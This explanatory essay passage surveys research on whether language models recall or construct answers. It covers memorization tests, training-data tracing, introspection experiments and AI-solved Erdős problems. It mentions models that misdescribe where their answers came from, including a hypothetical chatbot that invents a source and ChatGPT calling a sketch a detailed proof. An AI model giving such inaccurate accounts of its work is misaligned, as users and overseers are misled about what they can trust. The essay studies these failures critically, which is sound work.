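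Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, made answers less similar to the training text, most clearly in SmolLM2. Davydov and colleagues conclude that it teaches models to compose correct answers in new ways, but their example makes this less convincing. For the question of what happens if you swallow gum, the reference answer was that it passes through your digestive system. Before instruction tuning, SmolLM2 replied that swallowing gum is not harmful, which scored 4.88. Afterwards it warned that gum can block the digestive system and advised against swallowing it, which scored 0.51. The study counts both replies as correct, but the second hardly agrees with the reference answer, so some of the extra novelty may be mistakes that the correctness check missed.

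Searching by meaning handles paraphrase much better than counting n-grams does, but it may not handle reversals much better. "Always plant tomatoes in the same bed" and "never plant tomatoes in the same bed" share a subject, so the search would probably treat them as similar. The search also looks for the single closest passage, which may be a joke or the only page of its kind. Davydov and colleagues recommend using their scores to compare whole sets of outputs, and warn against using them to trace the source of a particular text. The largest model they tested has 1.7 billion weights, so the results may not apply to the far larger models behind popular chatbots.

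### When a match means memory

Even an exact match may show only that the text was easy to guess. A model could continue "she was born and raised in New York" with "City" without having seen that sentence in training. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that a match is evidence of memorization only if the model does better on text it learned from than on similar text it never saw, a test they call a matched comparison.

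One test used OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training text. It compared 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, which were in the training text, with 5,000 from entries dated 2024, which were too recent to be. The model was given 50 tokens of each passage and had to continue it. It got the next ten tokens exactly right for 7.54 per cent of the older passages. The 2024 passages gave a false-positive rate of 1.84 per cent, so about 24 per cent of the apparent memorisation was no more than good guessing.

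Longer matches are much better evidence. When the model had to get the next 50 tokens right, it succeeded for 0.74 per cent of the training passages, against a false-positive rate of 0.04 per cent. The 0.04 per cent came from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training text.

The comparison also shows that some methods would report that a model had memorized text that was not in its training data. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. Cooper and colleagues used it to get Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and also something a basketball player said in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

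A model can also have memorised text that it would practically never write. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author. Llama 3.1 70B assigned passages covering 68.5 per cent of the older novel a higher probability than anything in the newer book, apart from quotations of earlier material. But the model would be likely to reproduce only 12.3 per cent of the novel word for word within 100,000 attempts at each passage. A model may therefore have memorised the relevant page even when its output matches nothing.

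For practical advice, whether a model memorised a particular page matters less than whether many people wrote the same thing. A model might finish the sentence about tomato beds correctly because any competent model could guess the ending. The sentence would then fail the test for memorisation, even though thousands of pages gave the same advice. The matched comparison is most useful for showing that a ten-token match doesn't prove where an answer came from.

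### Tracing an answer while reading it

Most of these comparisons are research projects, but the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models, has built a tool that anyone can use. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe it in *OLMoTrace*. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of the training text of OLMo 2 32B, which a person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 26,000 years to get through. When a user asks the model something and turns the tool on, it works in five steps:

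1. It finds the longest runs of tokens in the answer that appear exactly somewhere in the training text.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, which are long or contain unusual words. It keeps about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each run.
4. It merges runs that overlap, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match those of the question and answer.

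The tool takes about four and a half seconds to process a typical answer. It is fast because its index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so the software can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

In one example, the model writes that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool highlights the phrase and shows documents that contain it, often with a link to the original website so the user can judge the source. The documents are not always relevant. A human judge rated their relevance from 0 to 3 for 98 conversations, using an earlier version of the settings. The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43.

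Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents the tool finds as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. If OLMo recommended putting glue on a pizza, the tool might well find the original joke, which would be very useful. It might also find ten articles making fun of the joke, and the user would have to read them. The number of documents doesn't show how many people had independent grounds for a claim.

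The tool also shares the weakness of n-grams. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on fragments of seven tokens, but much worse than a competing method on fragments longer than 15. Each changed name interrupted a match, and the short pieces that remained occurred in many unrelated programs.

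### Estimating which documents mattered

A document that resembles an answer may have had nothing to do with it, and a document that looks quite different may have taught the model what it needed. Influence functions are an attempt to measure this. They estimate how much more or less likely an answer would become if the training text gave a particular document slightly more weight. In simplified form,

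influence of document d on answer a ≈ gₐ · H⁻¹ · g_d

Here g_d is the change to the model's weights that would make the document more probable, and gₐ is the change that would do the same for the answer. If the two point in similar directions, learning from the document helps the model produce the answer. H describes how sharply the prediction errors respond to changes in the weights, and H⁻¹ corrects for this. For a model with billions of weights, H is a table with billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

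Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated how much individual training passages influenced the output of models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that the link between influential passages and the output became more abstract as models grew. Passages in one language could also influence output in another, which a search for shared words would not detect. But influence fell almost to zero when key phrases came in the opposite order. A page that named a remedy and then the disease might therefore have little influence on an answer that named the disease first, even though a human reader would find the page equally useful for an answer in either order.

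*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the method to argue that when models reason, they draw on procedures spread over many documents. Suppose the gardener asks how much plant feed to put in a seven-litre can. On this view, the model may have learned the steps from many pages about scaling up a recipe or diluting a cleaning fluid, none of which mentions plant feed or seven litres. A search for her answer would find nothing, even though people use the procedure behind it every day. The answer would still be much better founded than a guess, provided that plant feed can be scaled in this way.

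The evidence for this is uncertain because influence functions may not work well on language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested them on several tasks and found that they did poorly in most settings. One reason is the error in approximating H. Another is that the formula works best for a model that has finished learning, and it is often unclear whether a model has. The most serious problem is that changes in a model's weights don't always correspond to changes in its behaviour, so a method that measures changes in weights may be wrong about behaviour. Grosse and colleagues are more confident in the method, so for now the claim about procedures is best treated as plausible but unconfirmed. Other researchers look for traces of recall inside the model while it answers, which avoids searching the training text.

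### Answers that nobody could have written down

Some researchers set tasks whose answers almost certainly aren't in any training text. Models that could only rearrange their training text should fail these tasks. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) used invented languages. Its title refers to a well-known comparison of language models to parrots that repeat patterns of words without their meaning. The researchers described the rules of each language in English, without giving examples of the language. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two versions of Qwen, one of which reasons step by step before it answers.

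In one set of tasks, the models got a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. They were asked to write either an ordinary English story or a story in a new language built from those pairs. The rare pairs typically made up 0.2 per cent of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's English stories and 0.6 per cent in OLMo's. In the new-language stories, they made up 57 per cent for GPT-4o and 71 per cent for OLMo. The list was the same in both cases, so the models weren't simply echoing it.

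The hardest task was a translation that applied about 17 rules at once, and its correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the answer key, the reasoning version of Qwen typically scored 0.65, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen sometimes matched an answer key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in a few unrelated documents.

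The search covered OLMo's training text, but OLMo was one of the models that failed the hardest task. The training text of Qwen and GPT-4o is not public, so outsiders can't rule out that it contained something similar. But it is very unlikely to have contained these translations, because the researchers made up the rules. The results are therefore good evidence against the view that models can only rearrange memorised text.

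These translation results are much weaker evidence about advice. The prompt stated every rule, so the models only had to apply them, and the researchers could check each translation against a key. Nobody can give a chatbot the complete rules for what milk and coffee grounds do to a tomato plant, so a model that is very good at following stated rules may still be wrong about which rules hold in a garden.

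### What the text leaves out

In 2008, a search of the medical literature on compression stockings after a stroke would have found plenty of guidelines recommending them, but not the result of the large trial published the following year. Any method that compares an answer with a corpus has this limit, because it can only find what people wrote, which often leaves out what they did and how it turned out.

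A better search would not fix this, but it could show whether a piece of advice is common in print. Outsiders can't check even that for most popular chatbots, because the training text isn't public. Aerni and colleagues searched web pages instead. A match there shows that the text was public by early 2022, but a failed search may only mean that the text was on a page outside their collection. Most of the precise results come from models like Pythia, SmolLM and OLMo, whose makers publish their training text, but far fewer people ask these models for advice. If the gardener got her milk-and-coffee schedule from ChatGPT, she can search the web for it, but only OpenAI could check whether it was in the model's training text.

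## Can a model tell recall from construction in its own answers?

The gardener can't search ChatGPT's training text, but she can ask ChatGPT whether it remembered the milk-and-coffee schedule or put it together itself. The answer she gets is useful only if it depends on how ChatGPT actually produced the schedule. It may not depend on that, because ChatGPT was trained to write plausible replies and can write a plausible account of itself either way.

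A user might want a model to indicate whether its answer is correct, whether it recalled the answer or worked it out (the answer's provenance), and how widely people accept the claim. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, concerns only correctness.

Suppose a gardener asks a chatbot how much plant feed to put in a seven-litre watering can. It answers 35 millilitres, with 95 per cent confidence. The answer is right, because the bottle recommends 5 millilitres per litre, and across many such questions 95 per cent of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. When she asks where the answer came from, it says it remembers the manufacturer's chart. There is no such chart; the chatbot multiplied 5 by 7. It also says most gardeners use this strength, but most use half. The chatbot is well calibrated about correctness but wrong about provenance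 and acceptance. If it had told her about the multiplication, she could have checked it in her head.

### Whether the answer is correct

Asking a model how sure it is can work fairly well. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared several ways of predicting whether a model had marked students' work correctly, and the model's stated confidence was the best calibrated. Larger models marked more accurately but weren't consistently better calibrated. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues that the evidence that models have degrees of confidence at all is inconclusive. The gardener can set aside this philosophical doubt as long as the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

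A model can be perfectly calibrated, though, even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it gets 93 per cent of questions right and says "93 per cent sure" every time, its confidence doesn't help identify the other 7 per cent. To test whether models can identify their own mistakes, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, gave several models short factual questions and, in a separate conversation, asked each model whether it knew the answer. The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages.

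| Model | Answers that were right | Claimed to know, when its answer was right | Claimed to know, when its answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% |

Gemini claimed to know almost everything, so its "yes" raised the chance of a right answer only from 92.7 to 93.3 per cent. Claude's "yes" was more informative, but Claude still got 82 per cent of the questions right when it had said it didn't know the answer. Park and colleagues summarise this ability in one number:

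d′ = z(share of right answers it claimed to know) − z(share of wrong answers it claimed to know)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A score of 0 means the claims carry no information, a score of about 1 is moderate, and 2.5 or more is close to perfect. The three models scored between 0.68 and 0.95.

### Why once-seen facts invite confabulation

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains some confabulation with Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in her net. By this method, the chance that her next butterfly belongs to a species she hasn't caught is about 20%. If nearly every species had turned up several times, she would have little reason to expect a new one.

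Training text is a sample of facts in much the same way. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, are arbitrary because nothing else predicts them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, about a fifth of similar questions about birthdays will probably concern ones that never appear in it. A model that always answers will give plausible dates for these, nearly all of them wrong. Its error rate on all such questions is therefore at least roughly the share of facts that appeared once. It can avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know.

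An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), gives a related bound:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

Calibration here instead measures how closely the probabilities a model gives to statements match how often such statements occur, regardless of the confidence the model states. The paper's example is everyday posts about who did what, when, where and why. If half of them report something found nowhere else, a calibrated model would make up about half of the posts of that kind that it writes. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result by saying that the hallucination rate roughly equals the share of probability that belongs to unseen facts. As *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) points out, perfect calibration on rare facts could force a model to give some probability to false statements.

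This doesn't explain every invention. Most titles of published papers appear many times, so the 2023 argument gives no statistical reason for a model to make them up, and an invented Dutch field trial needs another explanation. Gardening advice is also less arbitrary than a birthday, because general knowledge about plants rules out much of what a model might otherwise invent. The risk is greater for a detail that is hard to guess from the other steps, like the two days of standing in the manioc recipe.

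### A direction between recall and reasoning

Researchers looking for provenance inside a model start with its activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used a method called difference in means. They gave models questions that call for reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and questions that call for recall, such as the capital of the United States. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, and then calculated

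direction = average activations on reasoning questions − average activations on recall questions

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 2) for reasoning and (1, 3) for recall. The direction is the difference between them, (4, −1). To score a new question, we multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and add the results. The reasoning average scores 18 and the recall average scores 1. A new question with the numbers (4, 2) scores 14, so it looks much more like a reasoning question. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

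Hong and colleagues tested four families of small models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each question in a broad examination needed, then compared its ratings with the questions' scores along the direction. The rank correlation was 0.84 for one model and 0.75 for another, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. Programming tasks, which need both memory and reasoning, scored near the middle.

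They also changed the activations while the models answered questions. Adding some of the direction raised Gemma 2's accuracy on the examination's reasoning questions from 29.2 to 44.7 per cent, and subtracting some raised its accuracy on the recall questions from 37.5 to 50.1 per cent. Most other gains were much smaller, and a few scores didn't change. One model had reasoned that a sound wave with four times the frequency must travel at a quarter of the speed. After the researchers pushed it towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed stays the same.

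The most relevant result for provenance comes from Hong and colleagues. When they pushed models away from reasoning, accuracy fell less on a well-known set of school mathematics problems than on versions with changed numbers. They suggest that the original problems were in the training text and that the models were partly recalling the answers. If so, the models solved nearly identical questions differently, but this is an inference, because the researchers didn't trace the problems in the training text.

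The direction is weaker evidence of whether an answer was recalled or constructed than its name suggests. The researchers measure it before the model starts its answer, so it mostly reflects the kind of question asked. A model could recite a memorised solution to a problem that looks as though it needs reasoning. The correlations also show only that the direction agrees with another model's judgments of the questions.

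*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested whether the direction stays the same after further training. It used one very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and 400 questions of similar length, half of them mathematics and half factual recall. A single direction sorted 99.75 per cent of the questions correctly. Nabi then recalculated the direction in a version of the model that had been trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The new direction sorted the questions almost as well, but its average cosine with the old one was only 0.453, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Anyone using such a direction to monitor a chatbot would have to check it again after each round of training.

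Nabi also found that a simple program using only the words in each question sorted 96 per cent of the questions correctly. Much of what the direction picks up may therefore be the difference between mathematics and trivia questions.

Even if a direction separated recall from construction perfectly, researchers would be reading it from outside the model, and the gardener would still see only the model's words. A model may contain a signal that has no effect on what it writes about itself, just as a patient can have a blood pressure that a doctor can measure but the patient can't feel. To report where an answer came from, the model would need that signal to influence its words, and learning to predict text doesn't guarantee that it will.

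### Remembering who wrote what

A simpler test is whether a model can tell its own words from the user's. Psychologists call this reality monitoring, which in people means telling what they perceived from what they imagined. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a human experiment for six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. In some trials, a model received a pair of words and copied the second. In others, it received only the first word and made up the second. The model then had to say whether the second word had come from the user or from itself.

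When asked straight after each word who had supplied it, every model recognised its own words every time, which was easy because the word was in the same exchange. When the models worked through a whole block of pairs before being asked about any of them, accuracy fell to 47.6 per cent for their own words, slightly below chance, and was 66.4 per cent for the user's. Without feedback the gap was wider, at 38.5 and 76.3 per cent, so the models tended to credit the user with words the models had made up. Feedback brought both figures to about 57 per cent, though one model began swapping its answers. After the delay, the models' confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right.

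This experiment concerns the conversation, so it provides no direct evidence about training text. But the conversation should be the easier case, because the model can draw on a record of who wrote what, and it has no such record of its training.

### Memory that passes for ability

A model that can't separate memory from reasoning may also misjudge what it can do. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked four models to write science, technology, engineering and medical problems that they were confident they could solve. After each model had confirmed its confidence, the researchers altered the problems in ways not meant to make them harder, by replacing technical terms, translating the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and changing the numbers by about 15 per cent. Each model then had to solve the altered problem or say that it couldn't.

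GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 rejected 79 per cent of the altered problems, Mistral Large 58 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46 per cent. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models' confidence had come from memorised problems. The results show that these models, all now old, judged their abilities inconsistently. They are weaker evidence about memory, because the study never checked whether the original problems were in the training text. Some alterations may also have spoiled the problems, since a 15 per cent change can turn sensible data into nonsense, and the researchers inspected only a tenth of the samples.

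*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) measured memory more directly, by giving nine models the first 40 per cent of well-known riddles and checking how closely they could reproduce the rest. Stronger memorisation was associated with higher accuracy on the original riddles but lower accuracy on altered versions in which the old answer no longer fitted. These results suggest that models sometimes gave a remembered answer when the riddle needed a new one, but the study did not test whether the models could tell they were doing this.

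### Detecting a planted concept

If models can detect anything about their own internal states, they might one day be able to report where an answer came from. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic tested whether Claude could detect concepts planted in its activations. To find the pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded the activations when the model was about to discuss bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then added that pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

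Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best setting. The publicly released Claude models never claimed to notice an injection in 100 trials that had none. In one failed trial, when the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and then added that the ocean remained calm.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tests more directly whether a model can tell where its words came from. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called it an accident. If he had planted the concept of bread in its activations before that point, it more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Planting a different concept, or planting "bread" afterwards, didn't have this effect, so the model's judgement about its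 own words did depend on its earlier internal state.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the planted-concept test shows introspection, because a model might merely register that something is unusual. They repeated the test on open models and added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some topic but its activations were left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often mistook these prompts for planted concepts. When Llama could choose between a manipulated prompt, a planted concept and neither, it did little better than chance. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models, and they don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection.

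Models may have more of this ability than ordinary questions bring out. *Latent Introspection* (2026) looked for signs of detection in the probabilities an open model gave to possible answers, which can reveal a signal too weak to change the answer itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Rivera and Africa trained models to detect planted concepts with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy, and to name 71.2 per cent of concepts they hadn't been trained on. But a planted concept is much easier to notice than the origin of a piece of advice.

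Lindsey also cautions that a model can answer questions about its knowledge correctly without examining that knowledge. In an earlier case study, he and others found that the mechanism that registers whether a name is familiar seemed to operate separately from those that retrieve facts about the person. So a model could correctly say it has heard of a minor botanist and then invent the title of her book.

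### How strongly experts agree

Acceptance is partly a question about the world, so a model could answer it without introspection. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) tested this in *ClimateX* using reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose experts grade many statements by the strength of the evidence and how far specialists agree. The researchers collected 8,094 graded statements and asked models to grade 300 of them as low, medium, high or very high confidence.

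GPT-4 did best, with 47 per cent correct after seeing four examples, while three non-experts averaged 36 per cent. All three models in the study, which are now three years old, tended to overrate statements that the experts had graded low or medium. They were also noticeably better at telling the grades apart in a report from before GPT-3.5's training data ended than in two later ones. That suggests they were partly recalling the published grades, though the reports also covered different subjects.

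*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) examines a similar question in medicine, using 22 open models and 45,134 claims, including reversals of established practice like those found in trials of standard treatments. Researchers could read the grade of evidence behind a claim from the models' activations but not from the grades the models stated, so, as with the recall direction, the signal was no use to someone who only asked the model.

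Giving a program the papers to read doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *CalBrief* (2026), human checkers rated 61 findings as moderately supported by a set of papers. The grading method gave only 2 of them that rating and rated the other 59 lower, often because the papers lacked some broader kind of evidence that was never claimed for the finding. This method tended to be too cautious, whereas ClimateX's models tended to be too confident, so a user can't correct for the error by always trusting a model's grades a little less.

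None of these tests measures how many people follow a practice. A chatbot could give the experts' exact view of compost and still be unable to describe what growers do.

### Training models to name their sources

Developers can train models to judge their own correctness better. Park and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of a model and asked each copy both a question and whether it knew the answer. They then shifted the model's weights towards the copies that scored best. A copy got two points for a right answer it claimed to know, one point for either a right answer it claimed not to know or a wrong answer it admitted not knowing, and nothing for a wrong answer it claimed to know. If they had rewarded only honest admissions, a model could have scored full marks by answering every question wrongly and saying it didn't know.

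After training, the d′ scores of five small models rose from between 0.04 and 0.64 to between 0.89 and 1.02, about as high as those of the large commercial models or slightly higher. The improvement carried over to other sets of questions, to languages other than English, and to made-up facts that the researchers had taught a model beforehand. This is good evidence that the models learned more than a list of questions to be wary of. But the best of them was still wrong on 30 per cent of the questions it claimed to know, and the training did not address where an answer came from.

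Training a model to identify the sources of its answers requires labels in the training text. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which developers first insert an identifier into each document, then teach the model to give the right identifier when it answers. The method worked when they also added altered versions of the documents.

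Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, extended the idea to encyclopedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and documents new to the model. Their starting point was that models can answer correctly and still make up a citation. One version of their method adds an identifier to the end of each document. Another also trains the model on many restatements of the document's facts, in different words and combinations. They tested questions that needed a single fact and longer answers that drew on several. They found that combining citations from memory with citations from a search made answers more robust when the search returned irrelevant pages.

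Only developers can add such labels, so the gardener can't use either method on a chatbot that somebody else has already trained. Where labelling works, it would help with a claim that few sources support, because she could open the cited page and find that it was a joke. It could also help a mathematician whose model has reused an old proof without credit. But a citation shows which document the model has linked to a claim, and the model may have learned the claim from a different one.

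Correct citations could even make a recombination look better supported than it is. Suppose a model trained in this way gave the gardener her milk-and-coffee schedule with two sources, one for the milk and one for the coffee grounds. Both pages might exist and give the advice the model attributed to them. The links would probably make the schedule more convincing to her, though neither page's author had tried the two together.

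## Can specialists tell a new result from a forgotten one?

A plant pathologist could judge the milk-and-coffee schedule better than the chatbot that wrote it. But she would find it hard to separate whether it works from whether anyone has tried it, because the best evidence that it works would come from someone having tried it. Mathematicians can separate the two questions, because they can check a proof line by line without knowing whether anyone has written it before. That makes mathematics the best-documented test of whether specialists can recognise something new.

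Most of the evidence comes from the problems of Paul Erdős, who posed more than a thousand besides the unit distance problem. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that collects them and marks each as open or solved.

### Ten problems listed as open

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's site and thought Problem 339 looked too easy to be unsolved. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

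Sellke accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, recounts what followed. Bloom called the post a "dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. The post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

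GPT-5 had supplied references, so the people who ran the search knew that the solutions were old. The confusion arose because a colleague left this out when summarising their work, not because anyone had misjudged a proof.

### Seven hundred problems

Two months later a team led by Google DeepMind went through Bloom's list systematically. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe how they ran Aletheia, a research program built on Google's Gemini model, on all 700 problems then marked open. They narrowed down its answers in three steps:

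1. A checker inside Aletheia, which reads proofs in ordinary prose, flagged 212 answers as possibly correct.
2. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly weeded out wrong answers until 27 candidates remained.
3. Specialists examined those 27 closely, and asked outside experts about any proof that was right but might not be new.

The team could not clearly grade 12 of the 212 answers, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of the correct ones answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Only 13 (6.5 per cent of the 200) solved the problem he intended.

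Judging what Erdős intended took real work. Aletheia had not seen the definitions on Bloom's site, so it often chose a valid but different meaning for a technical term. For Problem 75, it correctly solved a problem that was far from trivial, but outside experts then pointed out that it wasn't the problem Erdős had intended. The site had copied the statement accurately from one of his papers, where he had misstated the problem.

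Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 successes into four categories.

| Category | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Found what seems to be the first correct solution | 2 |
| Partial AI solution | Found what seems to be the first correct solution to one part of a problem | 2 |
| Independent rediscovery | Worked out a solution that people later found in earlier work | 4 |
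| Literature identification | Reported that a solution was already in print | 5 |

So four solutions count as new, down from the nine the team once counted. The team and outside experts found earlier work that reduced the number to five before the study came out in January 2026. It fell to four in the version of 5 February, after Wouter van Doorn, a regular on Bloom's site, noticed that the solution to Problem 935 used a construction he had posted there. Feng and colleagues attribute all of these reductions to difficulties with the literature, not to mathematical errors. They found it harder to establish whether a solution already existed than to verify it, and they describe their remaining count as an upper bound.

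The specialists did not always agree about correctness either. Five of them graded Aletheia's original answer to Problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth thought one step was too loose because it relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". They could not agree and ended up using a different answer from the program. Writing the step out in full can at least resolve a dispute like that, and one of the team has since put the solution into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But Lean can't show whether anyone has proved the result before.

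### Two proofs that turned out to be old

Problem 397 shows how different the two judgements can be. Write B(m) for the number of ways to choose m things from 2m, so that B(2) = 6, B(3) = 20, B(4) = 70 and B(6) = 924. The problem asks whether there are only finitely many ways for two products of such numbers to be equal when no m appears twice. Aletheia gave a formula that produces endless examples. The first is

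B(3) × B(4) × B(50) = B(2) × B(6) × B(49)

B(50) is exactly 3.96 times B(49), so the two sides are equal if 20 × 70 × 3.96 equals 6 × 924. Both products equal 5,544. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this in a minute.

Finding out whether the answer was new took much longer. Other people got the same solution from GPT-5.2 Pro and a second AI system, and it looked new to them too. Then somebody found that the result had essentially appeared as a question on China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One user on a forum that discussed the question had complained that it was too easy.

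Erdős himself seems to have missed the answer to Problem 333. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that early on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof that he and his friend Liam Price had got from GPT-5.2. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no language model had previously solved an open Erdős problem by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed to a 1977 paper by Erdős and a colleague, which contains a theorem that immediately implies the answer. DeepMind's team already knew about the paper because Aletheia had found it earlier that month. Feng and colleagues note with some puzzlement that the paper is older than the question.

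By 4 January Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. The mathematician Terence Tao called it a milestone, but added that similar results had been proved by similar methods. He also noted that in most previous cases people had later found a published solution. The same month, he wrote that the problems AI had solved entirely by itself had short solutions that mostly followed a standard technique.

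Mathematicians rarely publish something that is already known, but Feng and colleagues think this kept happening because these solutions are so simple that nobody would have paid them much attention if a person had found them. They suspect that people worked out even the four apparently new ones years ago and didn't think them worth publishing. A problem's age is a poor measure of its difficulty. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports Tao's warning that a problem can stay open for 50 years because hardly anyone has tried it.

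### Worked out again, or remembered?

A model that produces an old proof may have worked it out afresh, or it may have learned the proof in training and reproduced it without credit, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". Aletheia can't reliably identify which happened, for the same reasons that a chatbot can't reliably identify the source of its gardening advice. The team therefore searched Aletheia's reasoning logs for signs that it had opened the earlier work. Such logs can show what a model read while solving a problem, but not what it had learned in training.

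Dates can sometimes help rule out copying from a particular source. Van Doorn posted his construction on 20 November 2025, after the training cutoff of Aletheia's underlying model, and the logs show that Aletheia never opened his page, so it can't have copied him. It may still have learned the idea elsewhere, since experts know the argument well and Feng and colleagues rate it as an exercise for graduate students.

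Aletheia's solution to Problem 1089 is more suspicious. The problem is to find how many points in a space of many dimensions are needed to guarantee a given number of different distances between them. A 1981 paper, apparently written without knowledge of Erdős's question, answers it in a remark. Aletheia never opened that paper, but its reasoning mentions the paper's sequel many times. Feng and colleagues think subconscious plagiarism is very likely here. They say that human experts found the remark, whereas Scientific American credits Gemini.

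Most earlier solutions are older than the model's training data, so dates seldom help determine whether the model drew on them. In those cases a specialist can show that two arguments match but not that one came from the other.

### Questions whose answers only the authors knew

One way to avoid the trouble caused by old solutions is to test models on questions whose answers are known but unpublished. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) did this in February. Eleven mathematicians posed ten questions from their own unfinished research, each with a proof of about five pages or less, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. They had first tried the questions on leading models, partly to check for existing answers they didn't know about.

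One question still had a precedent, a partial proof that Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal in 2014, had overlooked on his own website. The Wayback Machine, which archives old web pages, had kept a copy. Hairer describes the page as a very short sketch, far less detailed than a publishable proof. In the team's tests, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro quoted the sketch but wrongly described it as containing a detailed proof.

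Tamara Kolda set the tenth question and thought the best answer from a model improved on hers. It needed less computation and used an insight she hadn't had, though it seemed obvious once she saw it. Because she knew models often bring up existing solutions, she searched for a few technical terms and found the main idea in an earlier paper, which the model hadn't cited. A non-specialist would hardly have known which terms to search for, and Kolda might not have looked if she had simply been impressed.

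The second round, in June, used 30 expert referees. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten new problems to four AI systems, which they identified to the referees only by animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three referees graded each of the 39 solutions for correctness and commented on its novelty and citations.

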